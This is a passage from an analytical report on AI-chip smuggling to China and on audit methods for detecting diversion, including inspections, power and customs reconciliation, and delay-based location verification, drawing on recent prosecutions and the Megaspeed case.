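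Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive says the men deceived the company, and its independent directors have opened an investigation that includes its trade compliance programme. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said in November that it was also investigating Super Micro, as part of an inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases. The ministry complained of limited cooperation from the company, which disputes this, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

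### Servers that were to stay in Taiwan

On 24 August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, over exports of AI servers to China, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The sale documents stated that 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips would remain in Taiwan. Prosecutors say those documents were false, as The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* reports. They allege that 74 of the servers reached China, some through Indonesia and Japan. Officials seized the other 56 at Taiwan's border, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026).

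A sale of this size should have led to a visit, because company staff must make on-site checks of any customer that buys more than eight high-end AI servers, according to a prosecutors' document described by PBS. The OECD page *Nvidia and Supermicro Executives Charged in AI Chip Smuggling Scheme to China* (2026) mentions "fake inspections", but it is an AI-generated summary and gives no details of them, so it is weak evidence about who visited the customer or what they saw.

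Even an honest visit to a customer around the time of the sale can only show that the customer exists and perhaps that it has somewhere to put the servers. The documents in this case included a promise that the servers would stay in Taiwan, and only a check after delivery can test that.

Border checks did better, finding 56 of the 130 servers, or 43 percent. A server that is supposed to stay in Taiwan has no obvious reason to be in an export shipment, so customs officers who find one there can see that it contradicts the sale documents without visiting the customer. If a registry listed the serial numbers of servers sold for use in Taiwan, officers could look up a server when they opened a crate. The lookup wouldn't work if the labels had been removed, but an AI server without a serial number is suspicious too.

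Eight of the nine defendants face charges of breach of trust and forging documents, and three are also charged with embezzlement. Nvidia has said it will work with the Taiwanese authorities, and Super Micro describes the two defendants linked to it as former employees. The charges don't establish that either company knew of the exports.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Fake servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried real labels, which made them look genuine. US officials announced another case, Operation Gatekeeper, in December 2025, in which genuine Nvidia chips were allegedly mislabeled to look like something else.

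The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu, one of three men it covers, pleaded guilty in October 2025 together with his Texas company, Hao Global. He and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. More than $50 million from China helped fund the scheme. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

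The other two, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, were in custody awaiting further proceedings when the department made its announcement. According to the complaint against Gong, his alleged partners bought chips through straw purchasers, who pose as the real customer. They told sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at several US warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with ones bearing the name of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". The export papers described the goods as generic computer parts.

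If the seller's records show an American customer, the chip appears to be staying in the country, so BIS has no export to follow up with an end-use check abroad. When the chip does leave, the export filing lists a different product, so someone searching the filings for H100s wouldn't find it.

An auditor who trusts labels will count a replica as a real chip, and so miss an existence error. Relabelled chips cause the opposite error, because she will overlook a chip that is present and miss a completeness error. Attestation would reveal both errors, but the chip has to be switched on, which a port officer is unlikely to be able to do. The officer could instead compare the board with a photograph of the real product.

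Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to tell them not to say that the goods were going to China. Arnold & Porter (2025) call these "sham inspections", but the Justice Department's wording doesn't show that they were compliance checks. The inspectors may have been confirming only that the goods were what the customer had ordered. An auditor can therefore conclude little from an inspection report in a shipment's file without knowing who hired the inspector and what the inspector had to confirm.

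Federal authorities detained some of the equipment, and Yuan allegedly discussed a cover story to get it released. The department doesn't explain how the investigation began. It reports seizures of more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

Some of the signs of diversion were in bank records. On 15 January 2025, a firm called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million, according to court documents described by The Wire China. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, the circuit boards that hold the chips, with a total of 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, the first for 32 boards.

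This may not have looked odd in Lenovo's records, since sellers often split large orders. Lenovo also couldn't see Hsu's bank account. But a seller can ask a small company where it is getting $55.6 million and who the 2,400 chips are for, then contact those customers directly.

### The arrest of 1 October 2026

The most recent of the four cases involves no reported inspection. US authorities arrested Greg Lui, owner of the California company Earthmade Computer, on 1 October 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced an indictment for smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China. The charges, which remain allegations, are conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20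 years in prison*.

Lui allegedly gave US manufacturers false documents about where the servers were going. He and others allegedly shipped them to Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, then on to China. Exports to Malaysia and Singapore didn't need a licence, as The Business Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* explains, so the manufacturers' own questions were the main check before the sale. The November rule lets officials examine the named user first where no exception applies, but someone could give false documents to BIS as easily as to a manufacturer.

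Payments were again a possible sign of diversion. Prosecutors claim that Lui received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies, according to Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*. Shipping companies normally move other people's goods, so an auditor who saw those payments would want to know whose money it was. The payments would be in Lui's accounts and his bank's records, but not in a chip registry.

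One of Lui's orders allows a rough estimate of how many servers were involved. It was for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, and the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy about 8,900. The second figure is probably too high, because that case includes newer and more expensive models. The Justice Department doesn't give the total number of servers for either case. In its Super Micro statement, an FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers" diverted, while the description of the scheme mentions thousands of dummy servers. An auditor can't check a registry against a dollar value and would need the serial numbers on the invoices.

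### Why these cases give no failure rate

These cases don't show how often inspections fail, because they include only the schemes that investigators found. A staged inspection that goes undetected goes into the statistics as a success, so a favourable rating from BIS doesn't rule out that the buyer fooled the inspector.

The public also learns of diversions long after they happen. Lui's alleged shipments took place two to three years before his arrest. Few diversions from 2026 will have reached a court yet, so counting cases by year would make recent inspections look more effective than they are.

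Prosecutors also need evidence they can use in court, such as camera footage, messages or bank transfers, and careful smugglers leave less of it. The methods in these indictments may therefore be cruder than the ones that still work, and an inspector who learns only to look for loose stickers could miss the more sophisticated methods.

Nobody has counted how many honest buyers show the signs of diversion. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 buyers are diverting chips, and that all 20 place a sudden large order, as do 10 percent of the honest buyers. An auditor who visits everyone with a sudden large order will visit 118 companies, 98 of them honest. The sign is still useful, because it raises her chance of picking a diverter from 2 percent to 17 percent, but it isn't proof.

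BIS could measure how often inspections fail by testing inspectors on cases where it already knows the answer. A cooperative data centre could put replicas in some of its racks to see whether BIS officers notice. If they caught the replicas in all 59 of 59 trials, BIS could be 95 percent confident that they would miss fewer than 5 percent of similar ones. BIS could also pick past favourable checks at random and repeat them with attestation, although a site may have changed since the first visit.

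### Five patterns and the steps that answer them

In the most basic pattern, someone identified hardware by its label. Attestation is the remedy, but it would have helped little in the October case unless someone had first gone to look for the servers.

People with an interest in the sale also had influence over the check. In the Super Micro case, employees who wanted the orders approved allegedly helped lift holds and choose an auditor. A company can prevent this by letting only its compliance department lift holds and having that department report to someone with no sales targets. This may not be enough when the suspect is a co-founder who sits on the board, which strengthens the case for having BIS assign outside auditors.

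Advance notice gave people time to prepare the warehouse. Auditors who must give notice can ask for the site's camera footage and entry logs from the days before they arrive. In the Super Micro case, footage of the preparations existed. A dishonest site may refuse to hand over its footage or claim the cameras were broken, but either would be a reason to test more servers.

Repeated checks help only if each one builds on the last. The buyer's servers allegedly appeared in storage for both the August audit and the December inspection. Anyone who compared the two visits would have wondered why such expensive equipment was still in a warehouse, but Super Micro and the Commerce Department would have needed to share their findings to make that comparison. Construction delays are common and could explain the storage, but the auditor could then ask for the installation date and come back.

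Finally, in all four cases the records ended with a buyer who wasn't the real user. Sellers may be unable to track later resales, but they can check the buyer's claims with someone who doesn't work for the buyer. For large orders, they can also ask whether the site has enough power to run the servers.

| Pattern | Case | Sign that was available | Audit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity tied to a label | Super Micro; Gatekeeper, with real chips under a false name | Servers in storage that nobody had switched on; chips from an unknown brand | Switch on a random sample and test it by attestation over a direct connection |
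| Inspectors or reviewers with an interest in the sale | Super Micro; possibly Taiwan | Sales staff seeking to lift holds; a buyer paying for an auditor's entertainment | Have an outside body assign the auditor, and keep sales staff out of decisions on holds |
| Advance notice | Super Micro | Camera footage of people preparing the warehouse | Keep the sample secret until arrival, and ask for footage and entry logs from the days before |
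| Checks made once, or without reference to earlier ones | Super Micro; possibly Taiwan | Servers still in storage four months after an audit | Compare findings with earlier visits, and return after the planned installation date |
| Paper trail ending at a reseller or front company | All four | Deposits funded by third parties; payments from shipping companies; leases supplied only by the buyer | Confirm the user, the lease and the source of funds with outsiders, then find a sample of the servers at the user's site |

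## Checking the records against power, trade and network evidence

An auditor can find some false entries without visiting a site by comparing the registry with other people's records of it. The landlord knows how much power the tenant rents, the carrier knows what it delivered, and customs officers know what the importer declared. These people usually can't identify a particular chip, but a dishonest owner has to keep its registry consistent with all of their records.

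### Balancing the numbers

The basic check is reconciliation, which tests whether the chips that went into a site match the chips that are still there:

chips on site = chips shipped in − chips in transit − chips shipped out − chips scrapped

Suppose sellers have shipped 20,000 chips to a data centre. Of these, 400 are still on the way, the owner has moved 1,200 to another site, and 90 have failed and gone to a recycler, so the site should hold 18,310 chips. If its registry lists 18,900, 590 entries need an explanation.

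Where possible, the auditor should get each number from someone other than the operator: the seller for shipments in, the carrier for chips in transit, the receiving site for shipments out, and the maker or recycler for scrapped chips. If all four numbers come from the operator, she can check only whether they are consistent with each other. All the numbers also need the same cut-off date and the same unit.

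Reconciliation works on totals, so it won't reveal that someone has swapped one chip for another. It also has trouble detecting small losses. If the figure of 20,000 chips shipped in is wrong by 1 percent, the expected total is off by 200, so a gap of 150 is very weak evidence that chips are missing. Reconciliation usually works better for a whole company than for one building, because moves between the company's own sites don't change its total, so the owner can't use them to explain a gap.

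### The power test

The other check is whether the site has enough power to run its claimed chips. This requires a figure for the site's power use per chip, which is much higher than the chip's own power rating.

Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. Its server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, because the server also has processors, memory and fans. Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.74, which includes network equipment, gives 1,218 watts. A working figure of 1.3 kilowatts per H100 is therefore reasonable. For a newer chip rated at 1,000 watts, Epoch AI's factor gives about 1.7 kilowatts.

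Data centres also need power for cooling. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data centres every year, finds that the average site uses a little over 1.5 watts in total for each watt that reaches the computers. An H100 that accounts for 1.3 kilowatts of computer power therefore needs about 2 kilowatts from the grid. Data-centre leases normally state the power available to the computers, while a grid connection also has to supply the cooling. An auditor who divides a site's grid connection by 1.3 kilowatts will overestimate the number of chips it can run by about 50 percent.

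At 1.3 kilowatts each, the 18,310 chips in the example need about 24 megawatts of power for computing. If the lease provides only 12 megawatts, the site can run about 9,200 of them at once, and the rest must be switched off or located elsewhere.

These estimates are rough. The auditor may assume the wrong chip model, which changes the answer by about a third. Servers also rarely all draw their maximum power at once, so an operator can install more of them than the ratings suggest. It seems sensible to allow for an error of 1.5 times in either direction. A site that looks 20 percent short of power may be fine, but one that looks short by a factor of three is worth visiting.

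Too little power proves that some of the chips aren't running, but they may still be in the country. The test also can't confirm that the chips are present, since a hall with enough power could be half empty or full of other machines.

### OBON and its 100 megawatts

The power test matters in the Super Micro case, where smugglers allegedly filled warehouses with replica servers. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, identified the buyer of the $2.5 billion worth of servers as OBON, a Bangkok company, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. HeadTopics' *Thai-based OBON Corp. Suspected of Smuggling Super Micro Servers to China* reports that OBON's chief executive denies any involvement in smuggling. Bloomberg's sources also named Alibaba as one of the final customers, which Alibaba denies.

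US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON didn't have the data-centre space for its purchases. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, mentions 100 megawatts, apparently the power the servers would have needed.

Server prices provide a check on that figure. At $281,000 per H100 server, the price in the Lui case, OBON's $2.5 billion would buy about 8,900 servers. Internal records of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, include an order for 2,362 H100 servers at $578 million, or about $245,000 each, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). At that price, OBON could buy about 10,200. With eight chips per server and 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the servers would need 93 to 106 megawatts.

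If OBON had bought newer, more expensive models, the power estimate would change less than the number of servers would, because those models also draw more power. Megaspeed's records list 249 modules with Nvidia's GB300 chips for $804 million, or $3.2 million each, which is about the price of a full rack of 72 chips. A rack of that kind draws roughly 135 kilowatts. If OBON had spent all its money on these racks, it would have needed about 105 megawatts.

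Jensen Huang puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $50 billion, including land, buildings, cooling and computers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. At that rate, $2.5 billion would pay for a complete 50-megawatt site. OBON allegedly spent that much on servers alone, so the servers would have needed more than 50 megawatts.

The officials' figure is therefore plausible. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, according to Engadget, so a new 100-megawatt site would have been hard to miss. But outsiders can't complete the test without OBON's actual capacity, which published accounts don't give. They would also have to count its customers' sites. In May 2024, OBON announced plans to deploy Super Micro servers for another Thai company, Siam AI Cloud, according to HeadTopics.

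Nvidia rejects the criticism. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity for America, not a "red flag". The spokesperson argued that a start-up can borrow against its servers, which helps it get data-centre space. On this view, a buyer may reasonably have the servers before it has anywhere to put them.

Even a well-run project does have some equipment waiting to be installed. Huang says a data centre takes roughly four to five months to produce anything after its equipment arrives. But this delay explains only part of a gap this large. If a company spent $2.5 billion evenly over two years and needed five months to install each delivery, about a fifth of its servers would be in boxes at any time. The rest would still need around 80 megawatts.

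A planned site could explain a larger gap, but the buyer should then have a lease, a grid connection and a completion date, all of which the seller can confirm with third parties.

### Megaspeed's imports and its data centres

Megaspeed, which rents out AI chips in Southeast Asia, is a harder case because the public evidence fits both diversion and a badly delayed building programme. Between its launch in 2023 and November 2025, the company imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 GPUs, according to Crypto News Navigator, which cites Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data. More than half of the GPUs were from the Blackwell generation.

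Nvidia staff who visited Megaspeed's data centres saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips, leaving more than 60,000 unaccounted for. An Nvidia official said that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware hadn't gone to China, but wouldn't say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number missing from the data centres. Without that information, outsiders can't check whether all the chips are accounted for.

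Ordinary installation delays don't explain the gap. Most of the Blackwell chips had arrived more than six months before the customs figures came out, which is longer than the four to five months Huang describes.

The power test is inconclusive. Megaspeed's imports would need between 165 and 210 megawatts, whether estimated from their price or from the number of chips. Its Malaysian landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had set aside 68.4 megawatts for it, enough to run about 40,000 to 53,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that the landlord later gave this capacity to another cloud provider. Megaspeed's internal records, which Reuters reviewed and The Straits Times published, add a seven-year agreement from May 2025 for 96 megawatts and a proposed deal for another 100, due in two phases during 2026. They also list smaller leases without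 giving their power.

Megaspeed would have had room for everything it imported if all these sites had been built and running, but it would have lacked room for more than 80,000 chips if only the first was. Reuters couldn't establish which of the deals went ahead, who used all the equipment or whether Megaspeed had any export licences it needed.

The same records show how an investigator with access to contracts could check a company's account of where its chips are. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips, and an agreement with Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Reuters describes as Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, covers 2,248 computing modules. These may well be the same machines, recorded once as a purchase and once as a rental. If so, the investigator could ask Apex where the machines were and compare its answer with Megaspeed's. The records' total of $13.3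 billion is not a measure of hardware spending, because it includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, possibly including these two.

Thairath Online explains that US rules allowed companies to rent chips outside China to Chinese firms while Megaspeed was building up its stock, so a Chinese customer isn't by itself evidence of smuggling. Diversion depends on whether the servers stayed outside China. GZERO Media reports an allegation that some ended up at a technology company in Shanghai.

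Nvidia's account of Megaspeed's chips has changed. In October 2026, Huang said, "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," according to The Standard's *Nvidia's Huang says dealings with firm in US spy probe were 'normal'*. Under questioning by the Senate Banking Committee in December, he said that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections. Nvidia eventually got the impression that Megaspeed was unwilling to let it look at every box, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

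Both statements could be true if "deployments" meant only installed chips. But then the October count left out the boxed hardware, where most of the unexplained chips would have been. Counting every chip in the racks can confirm that those chips exist, but to show that none had gone missing, Nvidia would also have had to compare its count with the total shipped to Megaspeed, including chips that arrived through resellers.

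Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list in June 2025, a month after US investigators asked for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. Megaspeed seems to have kept receiving Nvidia hardware. Its internal records date the $804 million GB300 order, placed with the California supplier Aivres Systems, to July 2025, and the customs records include another batch of Blackwell chips in November 2025. A chipmaker's refusal to sell to a company doesn't stop a reseller that already has stock from doing so, which is another reason to check a registry against customs data as well as the chipmaker's sales records.

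The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department is leading a parallel criminal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Singapore is also investigating. In late November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to ship them US-controlled technology and will probably not get one. BIS cited a significant risk of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof that diversion happened. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but was still looking into it.

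### Customs data

The Megaspeed figures come from imports that the company declared openly. Customs data are much less useful for tracking onward shipments, because smugglers have good reason to misdeclare the goods.

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched trade records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one H100 server. The alleged diversion through OBON was worth nearly 190 times as much as all 50 shipments combined.

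C4ADS says that its findings almost certainly understate the volume. It had government records covering only six months, and it counted chips only where the available documents named them. A crate of H100s labelled as generic computer parts, as in Operation Gatekeeper, wouldn't be in the total. The study is good evidence that these routes exist and that some people used them without disguising the goods, but it doesn't show how many chips travel along them.

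### Purchase notices and invoices

Smuggled chips can show up in purchase records in China. Chinese law doesn't forbid local vendors from selling them, so buyers have less reason to hide the purchase. Chinese universities and research institutes bought restricted Nvidia chips through 2025 and 2026, some as recently as November, and the purchases are on public record, according to GZERO Media.

Tax records can be more specific. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* reports that invoices from China's tax authority list a sale of about 300 servers for $92 million by Sharetronic, a Chinese company, to a subsidiary in Shenzhen. Most were the same Super Micro model. The price of about $300,000 each is typical for a server with eight advanced chips. It isn't clear from the invoices which chips were inside or where Sharetronic got the servers, but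 every chip the servers could have held was under US export controls at the time.

A purchase notice may describe a plan that was never carried out, and an invoice may record a sale between two branches of one company. Neither document usually includes a serial number. If an investigator obtained a serial number, Super Micro could use it to look up the original customer, and the search would shift from a Chinese buyer to the first improper sale.

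### Satellite images

A satellite image can show whether a promised data centre exists and how much cooling it has. Epoch AI uses this method for its estimates of large sites, and a seller could use it to check a customer like OBON. If the customer says a 100-megawatt data centre will open in six months, the image should already show a building.

Satellite images are much less useful for small or shared sites. Ten megawatts in a large commercial data centre could power about 7,700 H100s, but a rented hall looks the same from above whether its racks are full or empty. Images also don't show which company's chips are inside. According to Engadget, Bloomberg found that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres that could hold 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Satellite images could confirm that the buildings went up, but not that the chips arrived.

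### Exposed monitoring software

Chips can occasionally be found from their network traffic. Data-centre operators can install an Nvidia program called DCGM Exporter, which publishes readings on the health and performance of their chips. It is meant for internal use, but some operators leave it open to the internet, sometimes without a password.

Lava, an Israeli security firm, used such readings to identify 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips on the network of state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The US doesn't allow exports of the B300 to China. At eight chips per server, 32 chips is four servers.

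Lava couldn't determine where the chips physically were. An internet address shows which company's network a machine is using, but a large telecoms company can have equipment and customers in several countries. The readings don't prove that the four servers are in a Chinese data centre, though that is the obvious guess.

The readings also lack attestation. DCGM Exporter doesn't sign them with a device key, so someone could publish false ones from an ordinary computer. That seems unlikely here, since Nvidia didn't deny the finding. A larger problem is that the method catches only careless operators, so the 32 chips are a minimum for one network, and an investigator can conclude almost nothing from a search that finds no chips. If the readings included an identifier that Nvidia could match to a sale, Nvidia could name the first buyer.

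### Estimates of the total

At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang abandoned the company's long-held position that its most advanced chips weren't reaching China illegally. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) reports that he spoke of "sources of leakages" between Nvidia and the final customer, and insisted that Nvidia had obeyed the law and never knowingly diverted anything. Press accounts of the hearing don't include an estimate from him of how many chips had leaked.

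Other people have tried to estimate the number, with very different methods:

| Estimate | Amount | Method | Period or denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS), 2025 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips; median 140,000 | Judgment based on press reports and other scattered evidence | 2024 only |
| US officials, in Bloomberg's reporting | More than 115,000 chips | Not published | Total so far |
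| Financial Times, cited by Epoch AI | More than $1 billion in chips | Press investigation | April to July 2025 |
| C4ADS | $13.4 million in chips | Shipments that name the chips | 2023 to 2025, from partial records |
| Nvidia | Less than 0.5 percent | Recent court cases | Not stated |

Epoch AI relies on cases that others have reported, including the Financial Times figure, the Super Micro indictment and the gap at Megaspeed. Adding up such cases can count the same chips twice. Servers worth about $510 million in the Super Micro case were shipped in April and May 2025, so some of them could also be included in the Financial Times' $1 billion figure.

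The CNAS estimate, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, gives a wide range, from 10,000 chips to more than 100,000. Both men have argued for a chip registry, so they aren't neutral on how much one is needed, but their median of 140,000 chips is consistent with the officials' figure. If that many went to China in 2024 alone, the total by late 2026 would be well above 115,000, and the officials say only that it is more than that.

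The Super Micro case makes six-figure totals easier to believe. At the prices used above, $2.5 billion would buy between 55,000 and 82,000 chips, depending on the model. If the allegations are true, one buyer accounts for around half or more of the officials' minimum.

Nvidia's figure may be consistent with this evidence, despite seeming to contradict it. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that diversion was "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases", and mentioned "tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries". Half a percent of 20 million is 100,000 chips, and the officials' 115,000 would be half a percent of 23 million. Nvidia and the officials could therefore agree on the number of smuggled chips but disagree about whether it is large.

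Nvidia hasn't published its calculation, but a rough version in dollars gives a similar result. The four recent cases in the United States and Taiwan involve about $3 billion of hardware in total. That is half a percent of $600 billion, so the denominator must be something like Nvidia's worldwide sales over several years.

Nvidia's figure is a poor measure for export control because most of the sales it includes went to a few large cloud companies that nobody suspects of smuggling. Including them makes the rate look low even if many chips go missing in Southeast Asia. An agency deciding where to send inspectors needs the rate among resellers and new cloud companies in the countries that smugglers use. The numerator comes from court cases, which leave out undetected smuggling, so the figure is better read as a minimum rate of diversion than as an estimate of the true rate.

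## Measuring where a chip is

Customs data, invoices and power estimates can suggest that chips have gone missing, but they don't show where a particular chip is. An agency can locate a chip remotely by using satellite positioning, looking up nearby radio signals or internet addresses, putting a tracker in the shipment, or timing how long the chip takes to answer a message. Timing is much less precise than satellites or radio, but most recent proposals for AI chips rely on it because the other methods are easy to fool or work badly inside a data centre.

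### Satellites, radio signals and internet addresses

A satellite receiver works out its own position from signals that satellites broadcast, and then reports it. Brass and Aarne (2024), in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, put the precision of GPS, the American system, at about 3 to 100 metres in most cases, which is good enough to pick out a building. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.)

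Inside a data centre, though, metal and radio interference disrupt GPS signals. A chip would also need an antenna, which makers of AI chips have little room to add. Because civilian GPS signals have no encryption, anyone can broadcast fake ones. One research team built a device that did so for about $200, and another steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. Some receivers can resist fake signals, but they typically need extra hardware such as several antennas, and only the military can use the encrypted signals.

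Europe's Galileo satellites offer a partial solution, because a receiver can check that their signals are authentic. A later memo, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* and based on interviews with academic researchers, suggests that data centres near the border of a restricted country could install Galileo antennas. But a rooftop antenna shows only its own location, so somebody would still have to prove that the chips were connected to it.

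Phone companies can locate a handset from nearby cell towers, usually to within 50 to 500 metres in a city. Wi-Fi routers at known addresses can also be used this way. A chip would again need an antenna, and the protocols behind these methods have a long history of attacks.

A chip's location can be estimated without new hardware by looking up its internet address in a database that lists where each address is supposed to be. But the entries can be wrong. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) cites a check of 6,042 relays in Tor, an anonymity network, that found 194 (about 3 percent) in a different country from the one listed. An owner can also route a chip's traffic through a machine in another country, so that the lookup returns that country instead. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) notes that experts generally consider timing more accurate than address databases,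 though far less accurate than satellites.

### Trackers in shipments

A shipment tracker is a small battery-powered device that finds its position by satellite or cell tower and reports it over the phone network. Unlike attestation, it works while the chips are switched off in a crate.

However, a tracker only reports its own location, and someone can separate it from the server. A tracker in the original packaging of the Super Micro servers, for instance, would have stayed behind when the logistics company allegedly repacked them. One hidden inside a server would have kept reporting the server's location until the battery ran out or somebody found it.

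Carriers also have tracking data that show how a package or container moved through their networks. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking these data against the licence application and the receiving warehouse's logs. The data normally end at delivery, so they can't show whether the buyer later shipped the servers on with another carrier.

| Method | Typical precision | What it locates | Main problem for AI chips |
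|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 3–100 m | The antenna | Poor reception indoors; fake signals |
| Cell towers and Wi-Fi | 50–500 m in cities | The antenna | Extra hardware; insecure protocols |
| Internet-address lookup | City or country | The network address | Wrong entries; redirected traffic |
| Shipment tracker | As for satellites or cell towers | The box or server holding it | Someone can remove it |
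| Signal delay | 10–1,000 km | The device that answers | Low precision; the chip must be running |

### How delay-based verification works

Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification, uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. If a chip answers a message quickly enough, it must be nearby. The party doing the measuring is a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The procedure adds a clock to the signed exchange used in attestation, and goes roughly like this:

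1. The chip and the landmark server open an encrypted connection, and the landmark server checks the chip's certificate.
2. The landmark server starts a clock and sends the chip a fresh random number, called a challenge, which the chip signs and returns.
3. The landmark server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature. The time on the clock is the round-trip time.
4. The landmark server repeats the measurement and keeps the shortest time.
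5. It converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
6. Other landmark servers do the same, and the verifier works out which places are within range of all of them.

Since nobody can predict the challenge, the chip can't reply before it arrives. Without the signature, any computer close to the landmark server could answer instead. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a more general scheme for proving the location of internet addresses, also adds signatures to ordinary pings. The landmark server keeps the time, so nobody has to trust the chip's clock.

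Repeating the measurement helps because congestion can only add to a message's travel time. The shortest measured time is therefore the closest to the true one. The memo suggests about 20 measurements in a row, while Kohls and Diaz used 200.

The distance calculation is simple:

distance ≤ (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

The division by two accounts for the message travelling both ways. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, but only about 200 km in optical fibre, which carries most long-distance internet traffic.

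A landmark server in Singapore could show that a chip is not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. If the chip replies in 10 milliseconds (ms), the signal took 5 ms each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away by fibre. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the signal could have travelled only 1,500 km each way.

If the reply takes 40 ms, the limits are 4,000 km and 6,000 km. The chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Singapore on a slow or roundabout connection. The measurement can't distinguish between them, so a slow reply isn't evidence that a chip is far away.

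A reply to the landmark server rules out Shenzhen if it arrives in less than 26 ms, assuming the signal travels through fibre, or less than about 17 ms, assuming it travels through a vacuum. Ruling out all of mainland China requires a faster reply, in less than 20 ms for fibre or about 13 ms for a vacuum, because the Chinese island of Hainan is only about 2,000 km from Singapore. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* also calculates the longest acceptable time this way, using the distance to the export-control boundary and the speed of light in a vacuum.

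The 10 ms reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore either, because the 1,000 km circle also contains Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Phuket. Suppose a second landmark server, in Jakarta, gets a reply in 12 ms. The chip must then also be within 1,200 km of Jakarta, which rules out Phuket, about 1,800 km away. Kuala Lumpur is inside both circles, so the chip could still be there. More landmark servers can shrink the area further, but only if their circles exclude part of what is left.

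### The time a chip spends computing

The measured time includes the time the chip takes to compute its reply, so each millisecond of computing widens the radius by 100 km if the signal is assumed to travel through fibre, or by 150 km if it is assumed to travel through a vacuum.

A signal takes only 0.1 ms to travel from the Singapore landmark server to a chip 10 km away and back. If the chip spent 25 ms signing the challenge, the server would measure 25.1 ms and calculate a fibre radius of 2,510 km, which would barely rule out Shenzhen and wouldn't rule out Hainan.

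The signing time therefore matters a great deal, but none of the sources cited here gives a measured one for an AI chip. The nearest published figure is for a different way of identifying chips, proposed by Tee and Happel (2026) in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They worry that someone with physical access could extract a device key, so they propose using tiny manufacturing differences between chips instead. Their program makes parts of a chip race to update a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed as a fingerprint, since that order varies from chip to chip.

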